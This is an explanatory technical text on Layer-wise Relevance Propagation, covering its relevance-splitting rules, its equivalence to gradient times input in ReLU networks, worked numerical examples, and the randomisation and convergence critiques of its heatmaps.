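The network first processes the input as usual, and the software stores every activation. LRP then sets the relevance of the chosen output unit to its score $S(x)$ and the relevance of all other output units to zero. From there it works down one layer at a time. It splits the relevance $R_j$ of each unit $j$ into messages, one for every unit $i$ that supplied it with a value. The relevance of a unit in the lower layer is the sum of the messages that arrive there:

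$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

The simplest rule for the messages, LRP-0, makes them proportional to the weighted inputs:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Suppose a network has inputs $x = (2, 1)$ and two ReLUs without biases. Unit A has weights 1 and 1, so its pre-activation is 3. Unit B has weights 1 and −1, so its pre-activation is 1. The score is $S = a_A + 2a_B = 5$, which gives A a relevance of 3 and B a relevance of 2. Two thirds of A's pre-activation came from $x_1$, so A's relevance splits into 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. B's pre-activation consists of 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, so its relevance splits into 4 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. In total, $x_1$ receives 6 and $x_2$ receives −1, which sum to the score of 5.

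The rule divides the weighted sum $z_j$, but $R_j$ is the relevance of the activation $f(z_j)$. LRP therefore skips the activation function and passes $R_j$ unchanged to the weighted sum, as Samek and colleagues describe for a ReLU in their 2015 comparison. Conservation requires this because an activation function has only one input that can receive its relevance.

This is why Bach and colleagues called their formula "applicable to non-linear and even non-differentiable or non-continuous neuron activations". They add that once $R_j$ is fixed, the activation function doesn't affect how the formula divides it. The activation function does determine the unit's output, though, and the size of that output affects how much relevance the unit gets from the layer above.

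Bach and colleagues present LRP as a set of constraints on the messages, and they say that different algorithms can satisfy these constraints and give different results. They suggest that further constraints could narrow the choice, for example that a larger positive contribution should never get a smaller share than a smaller one. The absence of derivatives therefore guarantees that some scores exist, but it doesn't determine which scores are right.

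In one experiment, they trained an older type of image classifier, which has a discontinuous component, to tell polygons from circles. The classifier compares each patch of an image with a set of typical patches and ranks these by similarity. The weight of a typical patch halves with each rank and drops to zero after the fourth, so it jumps whenever two of them swap places. The heatmap had positive scores near polygons, weakly negative ones near circles and scores close to zero elsewhere. This is encouraging, but they judged the map by eye and used derivatives for the classifier's final stage.

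### Rules for dividing relevance

LRP-0 divides by $z_j$, which is small when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The messages can then be far larger than the relevance they came from. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, warn that in very deep networks these values can build up until they reach the limits of computer arithmetic.

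The epsilon rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to keep the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Here $\text{sign}(z_j)$ is 1 when $z_j$ is zero or positive and −1 when it is negative. However, the $\varepsilon$ term absorbs some of the relevance. A unit without a bias passes back only the fraction $|z_j|/(|z_j| + \varepsilon)$ of its relevance, so a very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs almost all of it.

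The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation by handling positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{z_j^-}\right)R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

The superscript + keeps positive contributions and sets the rest to zero, the superscript − does the same for negative contributions, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the two sums. The signs here follow Bach and colleagues, so $\beta$ must be negative for negative contributions to count as evidence against the class. Montavon and colleagues put a minus sign in front of $\beta$ and require $\alpha - \beta = 1$, so their setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ is the same as $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ here.

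In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues also describe a gamma rule, which multiplies every positive weight by $1 + \gamma$ before dividing the relevance. This favours positive contributions without treating positive and negative ones separately.

Suppose a ReLU without a bias receives contributions of 6, 3 and −8 from three active units, so its pre-activation is 1. Suppose its relevance is also 1.

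| Rule | Contribution 6 | Contribution 3 | Contribution −8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | 3 | −8 | 1 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 3 | 1.5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

The third unit's score ranges from −8 to 0, although the network and its input are the same in every row. Some settings also give it the wrong sign. With $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$, which Bach and colleagues use to illustrate conservation, the third unit would score +0.5 even though it lowers the sum.

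The choice of rule depends on what the user needs. LRP-0 follows the network's arithmetic most closely, and the epsilon rule limits its instability. The alpha-beta rule lets the user set how much negative evidence the map contains. According to Montavon and colleagues, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ worked well on the image network CaffeNet, while $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. They report that including negative evidence makes heatmaps sparser, and that the epsilon rule had worked well in text classification.

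Users can also combine rules. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses explanations to find and fix networks that rely on misleading clues. To produce these explanations, it applies the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle layers and the $z^B$ rule near the input. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) uses the alpha-beta rule for image networks. For networks that play Atari games, it combines that rule with either a "flat" rule or one that splits relevance in proportion to squared weights.

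The input layer needs special treatment partly because every rule in the table gives a score of zero to an input of zero. The $z^B$ rule takes account of the lowest and highest values, $l_i$ and $h_i$, that a pixel can have. It replaces the weighted input $x_i w_{ij}$ with

$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$$

If pixels range from 0 to 1, a black pixel with a weight of −2 has a value of 2 in this formula. It counts as positive evidence because a bright pixel in its place would have lowered the sum.

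Biases complicate the conservation of relevance. When $z_j$ includes the bias $b_j$, as in Bach and colleagues' version of LRP-0, a fraction $1 - b_j/z_j$ of the relevance reaches the inputs. Koenen and Wright conclude that such scores only approximately add up to the prediction. The formulas in Samek and colleagues' 2015 comparison leave the bias out of the denominator, so the inputs receive all of the relevance, including any part due to the bias.

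### A gradient with a different factor

LRP-0 is closely related to backpropagation. Ancona and colleagues proved this for the epsilon rule with an $\varepsilon$ small enough to ignore and the bias included in $z_j$. Their proof works backwards from the output.

Suppose the relevance of each unit $j$ in some layer equals its activation times a factor $G_j$, so that $R_j = a_j G_j$. This holds at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and the factor is 1. Since $a_j = f(z_j)$, the relevance of a unit in the layer below is

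$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,f(z_j)\,G_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\,G_j$$

This again has the form $a_i G_i$, so the argument can continue down to the inputs. The new factor and the corresponding derivative are

$$G_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\,G_j, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,f'(z_j)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}$$

The epsilon rule's formula differs from backpropagation's only in using the activation function's output-to-input ratio $f(z)/z$ instead of its derivative $f'(z)$. Multiplying the result by the input gives the relevance, just as gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the input.

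To check this on the small network above, suppose A and B use tanh instead of ReLU. Tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The score is then about 2.52. The ratios are 0.33 for A and 0.76 for B, which give the inputs relevances of 3.71 and −1.19, and these add up to 2.52. Using the slopes instead, 0.01 for A and 0.42 for B, would give the inputs 1.70 and −0.83, which add up to only 0.87.

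The identity also makes the rule easy to implement. With a few lines of code, Ancona and colleagues made TensorFlow use the ratio in place of the slope, and its ordinary gradient routine then computed the relevance. A method "without gradients" can run on gradient software because LRP avoids only the derivative of the activation function. The derivative of a weighted sum with respect to an input is just the weight, so it always exists.

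The table compares the two factors at a large and a small pre-activation.

| Function | $f'(z)$ at $z=3$ | $f(z)/z$ at $z=3$ | $f'(z)$ at $z=0.01$ | $f(z)/z$ at $z=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 0.0099 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid | 0.045 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Softplus ($\beta = 1$) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 70 |
| Step | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 100 |

For the ReLU the factors are identical, so in a ReLU network the epsilon rule gives the same scores as gradient times input when $\varepsilon$ is negligible. This weakens the argument by Samek and colleagues that LRP heatmaps should be less local because LRP omits the ReLU's on/off factor. The epsilon rule doesn't include that factor explicitly, but it has the same effect: a ReLU that is off outputs zero, receives no relevance and passes none on. The unit's messages can be large as soon as it switches on. With $G_j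 = 1$, contributions of 5 and −4.99 give messages of 5 and −4.99, whereas contributions of 5 and −5.01 give messages of zero.

### When the ratio can replace the slope

The epsilon rule avoids derivatives only if the unit applies its activation function to one weighted sum, because the rule divides relevance among the terms of that sum. Bach and colleagues allow a slightly wider class, in which each term may be any function of a single input. A product of two inputs, as in the attention layers of language models, does not fit this form.

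The ratio $f(z)/z$ must also stay bounded as $z$ approaches zero. If $f(0) = 0$, the ratio is the average slope of the function between 0 and $z$, and Ancona and colleagues point out that it approaches $f'(0)$ as $z$ shrinks. For tanh, the ratio is never above 1.

If $f(0)$ is not zero, the ratio has an extra term:

$$\frac{f(z)}{z} = \frac{f(0)}{z} + \frac{f(z) - f(0)}{z}$$

A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its pre-activation $z$ is zero. At $z = 0.01$, this constant output contributes 50 to the ratio of output to pre-activation, while the response to the input contributes only 0.25. So the rule divides among the inputs an output that the unit would have produced without them. At $z = -0.01$ the ratio is about −50, so a tiny change in the pre-activation reverses the sign of every message from the unit, although its output barely changes. Softplus has the same problem because it outputs 0.69 at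 zero.

Bach and colleagues introduced their propagation formula for neural networks with tanh and ReLU as examples, and noted that both functions increase and equal zero at zero. The sigmoid and softplus show why the second property matters, because they also increase but are positive at zero. The remark is easy to overlook next to the broader claim about discontinuous activations.

Ancona and colleagues tested the epsilon rule on networks that read handwritten digits, with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid or softplus activations. For each set size, they removed 100 random sets of pixels from an image, one set at a time, and measured how well the total score of the removed pixels correlated with the change in the output, averaging the results over about a thousand images. The epsilon rule failed on the sigmoid and softplus networks, where its scores were concentrated on a few pixels. They suspected that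 very large ratios near zero were responsible, which fits the calculation above, but they did not test this separately.

DeepLIFT, a related method, avoids the constant term by measuring each unit's input and output as differences from their baseline values. Its factor is $(f(z) - f(\bar z))/(z - \bar z)$, where $\bar z$ is the unit's pre-activation at the baseline. For a sigmoid, this is the average slope between $\bar z$ and $z$, so it can't exceed the sigmoid's maximum slope of 0.25.

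Even with a baseline subtracted, the ratio for a step unit has no upper bound. The unit outputs 0 at zero and 1 just above it, so the ratio is $1/z$ for positive $z$, and two pre-activations on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together. The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the ratio below $1/\varepsilon$, but the size of a score near the threshold then depends mainly on the user's choice of $\varepsilon$.

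The step function causes this trouble because it jumps at zero, not merely because it is discontinuous. Rounding to the nearest whole number is also discontinuous, but its jumps are away from zero, and its output-to-input ratio never exceeds 2. At a pre-activation of 3.2 the ratio is 0.94, so relevance passes through almost unchanged, even though the gradient there is zero.

The same step unit can be written with its jump at different thresholds, and this can change the relevance that LRP-0 assigns. The temperature alarm from earlier, which outputs 1 above 30 degrees, can be written with no bias and a threshold of 30. LRP-0 then gives the temperature a relevance of 1 whenever the alarm is on. The same alarm can also be written with a bias of −30 and a threshold of 0. In that case, the temperature gets 1.6 and the bias −0.6 at 80 degrees, while at 30.1 degrees the temperature gets 301 and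 the bias −300.

### A score for a step unit

LRP-0 can assign relevance to inputs even where the gradient is zero. For example, a simple step network adds two inputs and outputs 4 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. For $x = (2, 1)$, the sum is 3, so the output is 4. The gradient is (0, 0) because no small change to the inputs affects the output. LRP-0 divides the 4 between the inputs in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives (2.67, 1.33).

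These scores are positive and add up to the output, but they don't match the effect of removing an input. The sum is 1 without $x_1$ and 2 without $x_2$. The output is still 4 in both cases, so leave-one-out gives (0, 0), the same as the gradient. Removing both inputs would reduce the output to 0.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players, takes such combinations into account. It starts with all inputs absent, adds them one at a time, and credits each with the change it causes. It then averages each input's credit over all possible orders. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues explain that the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies a certain set of fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that interchangeable players get equal shares. They also describe a simple version for networks that sets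 absent inputs to zero.

In the step network, whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 4, and the other adds nothing. Each input is first in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are (2, 2). LRP-0 assigns $x_1$ twice as much relevance as $x_2$ because $x_1$ is twice as large, but this difference in size doesn't affect the step unit's output.

The gap widens when the inputs have opposite signs.

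| Input | Pre-activation | Output | Gradient | LRP-0 | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 4 | (0, 0) | (2.67, 1.33) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 4 | (0, 0) | (8, −4) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| (2, −1.99) | 0.01 | 4 | (0, 0) | (800, −796) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |

Relevance is more useful than the gradient in the last two rows because it correctly identifies $x_1$ as the input that switches the unit on. But the sizes of its scores are wrong. The score of $x_1$ rises from 8 to 800 although its effect on the output is the same in both rows, and $x_2$ gets a large negative score although it doesn't switch the unit off.

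The ratio explains these numbers because LRP-0 replaces the step with a straight line from the origin to the unit's actual output. At a pre-activation of 3, the line has a slope of 4/3, and if the unit followed it, removing $x_1$ would lower the output by 2.67. At a pre-activation of 0.01, the slope is 400. The scores describe the line accurately, but the line matches the unit only at zero and at the current input.

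Leave-one-out and the Shapley value also depend on a choice, since both represent a missing input as zero. But they measure the network's actual output when inputs are missing, while LRP-0 uses only the values from a single run. The difference disappears in linear models without a bias, where Samek and colleagues show that LRP-0 equals the Shapley value. Their overview lists no such agreement for deep ReLU networks.

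### Max pooling

Max pooling has no weighted sum, so LRP needs a separate rule for it. The winner-take-all rule gives all the relevance to the largest input. When two inputs are nearly tied, a small change in either can move all the relevance from one to the other, just as it can move the gradient.

Bach and colleagues derived this winner-take-all rule as the limit, as $p$ grows, of a rule that divides relevance in proportion to $a_i^p$. With $p = 100$, inputs of 1.00 and 0.99 get shares of 73% and 27%. Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing relevance in proportion to the activations themselves, because then nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. Under their rule, the same two inputs get 50.3% and 49.7%.

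The same choice arises even without a pooling layer. Montavon and colleagues wrote the maximum of two positive inputs as a network of four ReLUs. With $f$ for the ReLU, it computes

$$h_1 = f(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = f(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = f(x_1 + x_2), \quad \max(x_1, x_2) = f\left(\frac{h_1 + h_2 + h_3}{2}\right)$$

At (1.00, 0.99), LRP-0 gives this network's inputs scores of 1 and 0. The unit that computes $x_1 + x_2$ passes 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0.495 to $x_2$, and the unit that computes $x_1 - x_2$ passes them 0.5 and −0.495. Swapping the input values changes the scores to 0 and 1, so LRP-0 has the same jump as the gradient. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ ignores the negative contribution and gives 0.505 and 0.495, which the swap changes only to 0.495 and 0.505. These scores are also the Shapley values for this function.

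## When is relevance the same as gradient times input, and what changes when it is not?

LRP-0 equals gradient times input in every network built from weighted sums and ReLUs, as long as each unit's bias is included in the denominator. LRP-0 and the gradient therefore jump at the same places in these networks, as they did for the maximum of two inputs. The other LRP rules break this equality and usually give smoother heatmaps, but some of these heatmaps hardly change when the network's later layers change.

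### How the denominators cancel

The equality already follows from the output-to-input ratio, which for a ReLU is the same as the slope. *Not Just a Black Box* proves it another way, by following relevance down through two layers. Let $k$ be the output unit, $j$ a ReLU in the layer below and $i$ a unit one layer further down. The relevance that travels from $k$ through $j$ to $i$ is

$$\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\cdot\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k = a_i w_{ij} w_{jk}$$

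A ReLU that is on outputs its pre-activation unchanged, so $a_j$ cancels $z_j$. The output unit's relevance is its own score, so $R_k$ cancels $z_k$. A ReLU that is off has $a_j = 0$ and passes nothing on. Adding up the routes through all units $j$ that are on gives

$$R_i = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{on}} w_{ij} w_{jk} = a_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}$$

Each further layer adds another fraction, and its denominator cancels in the same way. Ancona and colleagues note that Kindermans and co-workers also proved this equality in 2016.

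Relevance still equals gradient times input with max pooling if the largest input receives all the relevance, since the gradient also goes only to that input. If the network ends in a sigmoid or another function that turns scores into probabilities, the calculation has to start from the score before that step.

The relevance an input receives depends heavily on whether the denominator includes the bias. Suppose a ReLU has a single input of 0.1 with a weight of 1, and a bias of 1.9, so it outputs 2. If the ReLU's relevance is also 2 and the denominator includes the bias, the input receives 0.1, the same as gradient times input. Without the bias, the denominator is 0.1 and the input receives all 2, twenty times as much.

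A common complaint about LRP-0 is that it divides by sums close to zero. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, blame this division for its poor maps. When they applied LRP-0 to a small network that reads digits on an uneven grey background, the pixels it ranked highest were not very relevant. On the image network VGG-16, they found the results "quite disappointing". Their formula leaves the bias out of the denominator, so a small sum can inflate a score. If the denominator includes the bias, the small number cancels before it reaches the inputs, and apart from rounding errors the remaining noise comes from the gradient itself. *Not Just a Black Box* points out that computing gradient times input directly gives the same scores without division.

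In a ReLU network without biases, Integrated Gradients along a straight line from zero also equals gradient times input. Scaling the input by a positive factor scales every pre-activation by the same factor, so the same ReLUs stay on and the gradient doesn't change. Averaging gradients along the line therefore removes no noise, so for the experiments in their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues averaged over several paths with random starting points near zero.

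### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and no biases, and let $x = (1, 2)$:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2) = 1, \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2 = 5$$

Both ReLUs are on. Raising $x_1$ slightly raises $2h_1$ and $h_2$ by the same amount, so the slope along $x_1$ is $2 - 2 = 0$. The slope along $x_2$ is $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$. Gradient times input is therefore (0, 5).

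LRP-0 gives $h_1$ a relevance of 6 and $h_2$ a relevance of −1. The 6 splits into 2 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$. The pre-activation of $h_2$ consists of 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for $x_1$ and +1 for $x_2$. The totals are again 0 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$.

The positive-only rule, which is the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, gives $h_2$ nothing because $h_2$ lowers the score. It assigns all 5 to $h_1$, then divides it between the inputs of $h_1$ in the ratio 1 to 2.

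| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| LRP-0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Epsilon rule, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.42 | 2.92 | 3.33 |
| Gamma rule, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 0.64 | 4.36 | 5 |
| Gamma rule, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.21 | 3.79 | 5 |
| Positive-only rule | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

LRP-0 gives $x_1$ a score of zero, yet removing $x_1$ lowers the output from 5 to 4. The gradient extrapolates $h_2$ linearly from 1 to −1, which would cancel the loss through $h_1$, but $h_2$ stops at 0 and offsets only half of that loss. The positive-only rule gives $x_1$ too high a score because it ignores how $x_1$ lowers the output through $h_2$. A mild gamma rule comes closest to the Shapley values here, but the order could be different with other weights.

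The example also shows the jump that LRP-0 shares with the gradient. If $x_1$ stays at 1 and $x_2$ rises, $h_2$ switches off when $x_2$ reaches 4. Between $x_2 = 3.99$ and $x_2 = 4.01$, the output rises only from 9.98 to 10.02, but the LRP-0 scores change from (0, 9.98) to (2, 8.02). The positive-only scores barely change, from (2.00, 7.98) to (2.00, 8.02).

In deep networks, an input can be close to many such switching points, which causes shattered gradients. Samek and colleagues illustrate this with consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, where the gradient of VGG-16's "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself. On a network like this, LRP-0 multiplies that unstable gradient by the pixel values, so leaving out the derivative of the activation function does not make the explanation more stable.

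### Why the other rules give smoother maps

The other rules replace the gradient's on/off factor at each ReLU with one that falls gradually to zero as the unit approaches its kink. Suppose a unit without a bias receives positive contributions that add up to $p$ and negative ones that add up to $-n$, so its pre-activation is $p - n$. Under the gamma rule, the factor for a connection with a positive weight is

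$$\frac{(1+\gamma)(p-n)}{(1+\gamma)p - n}$$

With $\gamma = 0$, this factor equals 1 whenever the unit is on, as in the gradient. With a very large $\gamma$, it approaches $(p-n)/p$, the factor of the positive-only rule. A large $\varepsilon$ has a similar effect through the factor $z/(z + \varepsilon)$. The table shows how the factors change as the negative contributions grow, with $p$ fixed at 3.

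| Factor for a positive weight | $n = 0$ | $n = 1$ | $n = 2$ | $n = 2.9$ | $n = 3.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and LRP-0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Epsilon rule, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Gamma rule, $\gamma = 1$ | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Positive-only rule | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0 |

In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues describe the gamma rule as a smooth variant of the chain rule used in backpropagation. They compare this smoothing to SmoothGrad's, but LRP needs only one backward pass.

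The gamma rule also gives positive weights more influence than negative ones. With $\gamma = 1$, a negative weight counts half as much as a positive one of the same size. Positive and negative routes through the network then cancel less often, and fewer neighbouring pixels end up with opposite signs. The epsilon rule treats positive and negative weights alike and mainly weakens the messages from units that are barely active.

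The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ keeps negative evidence but fixes its total amount. In the worked example, it would give $h_1$ a relevance of 10 and $h_2$ a relevance of −5, although $h_2$ lowers the score by only 1. If $h_2$ lowered the score by 0.01, its relevance would still be minus the whole score, because the rule uses only the relative sizes of the negative contributions.

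Samek and colleagues measured how detailed the maps were by the size of their compressed image files. On VGG-16, the average was 1,828 bytes for LRP, with rules chosen layer by layer, and 5,795 bytes for a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. On ResNet-50, the averages were 2,928 and 5,978 bytes. They take a smaller file as a sign that a person can read the map more easily, but file size doesn't show whether the missing detail was noise or part of what the network had used.

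### Randomising the network's weights

A map that explains a trained network should change if someone replaces the trained weights with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image network, in 17 stages from the output layer down to the input layer, and compared the new maps with the originals after each stage. They repeated the test on smaller networks that classify digits and pictures of clothing, and also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

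Gradient saliency changed substantially when parts of the network were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map however much of the network was random. It is related to LRP's gamma rule, which Samek and colleagues describe as a gradient biased towards positive values, but it is not an LRP method.

With gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and measures of visual similarity stayed high. But the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survived because the method multiplies by the input. On a digit with a black background stored as zeros, for example, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. A reader can therefore mistake the outline of the input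 for evidence about the network. Adebayo and colleagues did not run LRP separately, but they cite its equality with gradient times input, so on these ReLU networks the finding also applies to LRP-0.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits. The team compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model.

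Nie, Zhang and Patel gave a theoretical explanation in the same year. According to Adebayo and colleagues, they showed that Guided Backpropagation and a similar method, DeconvNet, partly reconstruct the input. Under certain conditions, including random weights drawn from a normal distribution, the maps from both methods do not depend on the particular weights.

### Why positive-only maps lose the later layers

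*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) extended the criticism to LRP. Its main argument concerns how each unit divides its relevance among the units below it. Suppose unit A receives contributions of 3, 2 and −4 from three lower units, and unit B receives 2, −3 and 2 from the same three. Both pre-activations are 1. One explanation starts with a relevance of 1 on A and the other with a relevance of 1 on B, so their absolute differences add up to 2.

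Under the positive-only rule, A passes down (0.6, 0.4, 0) and B passes down (0.5, 0, 0.5). The absolute differences now add up to 1. The shares are never negative and always sum to 1, so no layer can increase the total difference. If every layer halved it, 15 layers would reduce it from 2 to about 0.00006, and the two explanations would be practically the same.

LRP-0 passes down (3, 2, −4) for A and (2, −3, 2) for B, and the absolute differences add up to 12. The large shares of opposite sign that make LRP-0 maps noisy also make the two explanations differ. Reducing those shares can therefore both smooth the map and remove the distinction between A and B.

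Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. The positive-only rule multiplies relevance by one matrix of non-negative shares per layer. If the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles, their product approaches a matrix of rank one:

$$C = c\,u^T, \qquad C v = (u^T v)\,c$$

The result is always the same map $c$ multiplied by a number, whatever relevance $v$ comes from the later layers. Software normally rescales heatmaps before displaying them, so the only visible effect the number can have is to change the map's sign. The last layer determines which class the network predicts, but in the limit it no longer affects the pattern of the map.

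Real networks have finitely many layers, and how fast the maps converge depends on how the layers are connected. In convolutional layers, each unit takes input from only a small patch, so relevance from different places mixes more slowly than in fully connected layers. But the later layers of ResNet-50 work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, and a few 3-by-3 patches cover most of that grid.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images for each. They replaced the relevance at the top with random numbers, passed it down and compared the results from different starts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions. The positive-only rule reached a median above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. Every modified rule they tested except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, though convergence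 was weaker for one alpha-beta setting on VGG-16.

They also changed the class to be explained without changing the network. For each image, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a structural similarity index that is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

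DeepLIFT's maps did not converge because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other during backward propagation. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, its maps converged too, as their theory had predicted. This is good evidence that the convergence comes from keeping positive and negative relevance apart rather than from backward propagation itself.

They suggest that few people had noticed the problem because standard image collections mostly show one kind of object per picture. A map that outlines the only dog in the picture looks like an explanation of "dog" even if the map would be the same for any other class. This may do little harm in some uses. In brain scans, for example, low-level details may be enough to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease when the data contain no competing evidence.

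### Are the randomisation tests fair?

Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the code for Adebayo and colleagues' earlier study, which had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomised. After correcting it, they found that the maps still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer, so the bug had exaggerated a real failure.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raised a more basic objection, that the result of a randomisation test depends on the images and the task. Its tests used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. In one task, one network learned to name the shape in a picture and another learned to name the digit. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. These tests gave no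 reason to prefer either method. The usual test images, with a single object in the middle, may therefore make some methods look less sensitive to the network than they are.

Binder and co-workers, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, criticised the top-down form of the test in their reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Randomising only the top layers leaves the trained lower layers intact, and these still respond to the same edges and textures. A unit that was strongly active still sends a large signal upwards, so it will tend to have a large influence on the output of the random layers too. Even a correct contribution map may therefore keep much of its shape. A method whose map changes completely is not necessarily more faithful, since a map of random numbers would also change completely at every stage.

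This weakens the case for using such tests to rank methods. It is a much weaker objection to Sixt and colleagues, because neither their theorem nor their comparison of two classes in the same trained network requires randomised weights. If the network gives "cat" and "dog" different scores for different reasons, identical maps for the two classes can't explain both scores.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps from modified backpropagation represent the input information that the network used in its decision, rather than a score for each input. It notes that such maps have helped detect spurious correlations, in which a network relies on a misleading clue. This is compatible with the convergence result, since a user may only need to see that the network picked up the clue. But this interpretation gives up the original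 claim that each relevance value is an input's share of one particular score.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of explanation methods, still lists failing sanity checks as the typical weakness of backpropagation with modified rules. Its example is Guided Backpropagation, which had the worst results in 2018, so the entry is weak evidence about the LRP rules now in use.

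### Which LRP rules converge

The results differ so much between rules that judging LRP as a whole would be misleading. The table uses Bach and colleagues' sign convention for $\beta$.

| Rule | Result in Sixt and colleagues' study |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | No convergence |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | Converges, by theorem and in experiments |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ | Converges in experiments |
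| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = -4$ | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| LRP-0 in fully connected layers, alpha-beta in convolutional ones | Partial on VGG-16, converges on ResNet-50 |

LRP-0 and the epsilon rule with a negligible $\varepsilon$ do not converge in this way, because on ReLU networks they are gradient methods. Sixt and colleagues make this point about LRP-0 and do not count it among the modified rules. The rules that do converge are among those that give LRP its smoother maps. Large values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can prevent convergence, but Sixt and colleagues found that the maps then became rather noisy.

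The mixed rule in the last row is closer to how people use LRP. On VGG-16, its maps changed when the weights did, because LRP-0 carried information through the three fully connected layers at the top. In the layers below, which used the alpha-beta rule, that information could make whole regions brighter or darker but could not bring out different details within them. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and the mixed rule did not prevent convergence there.

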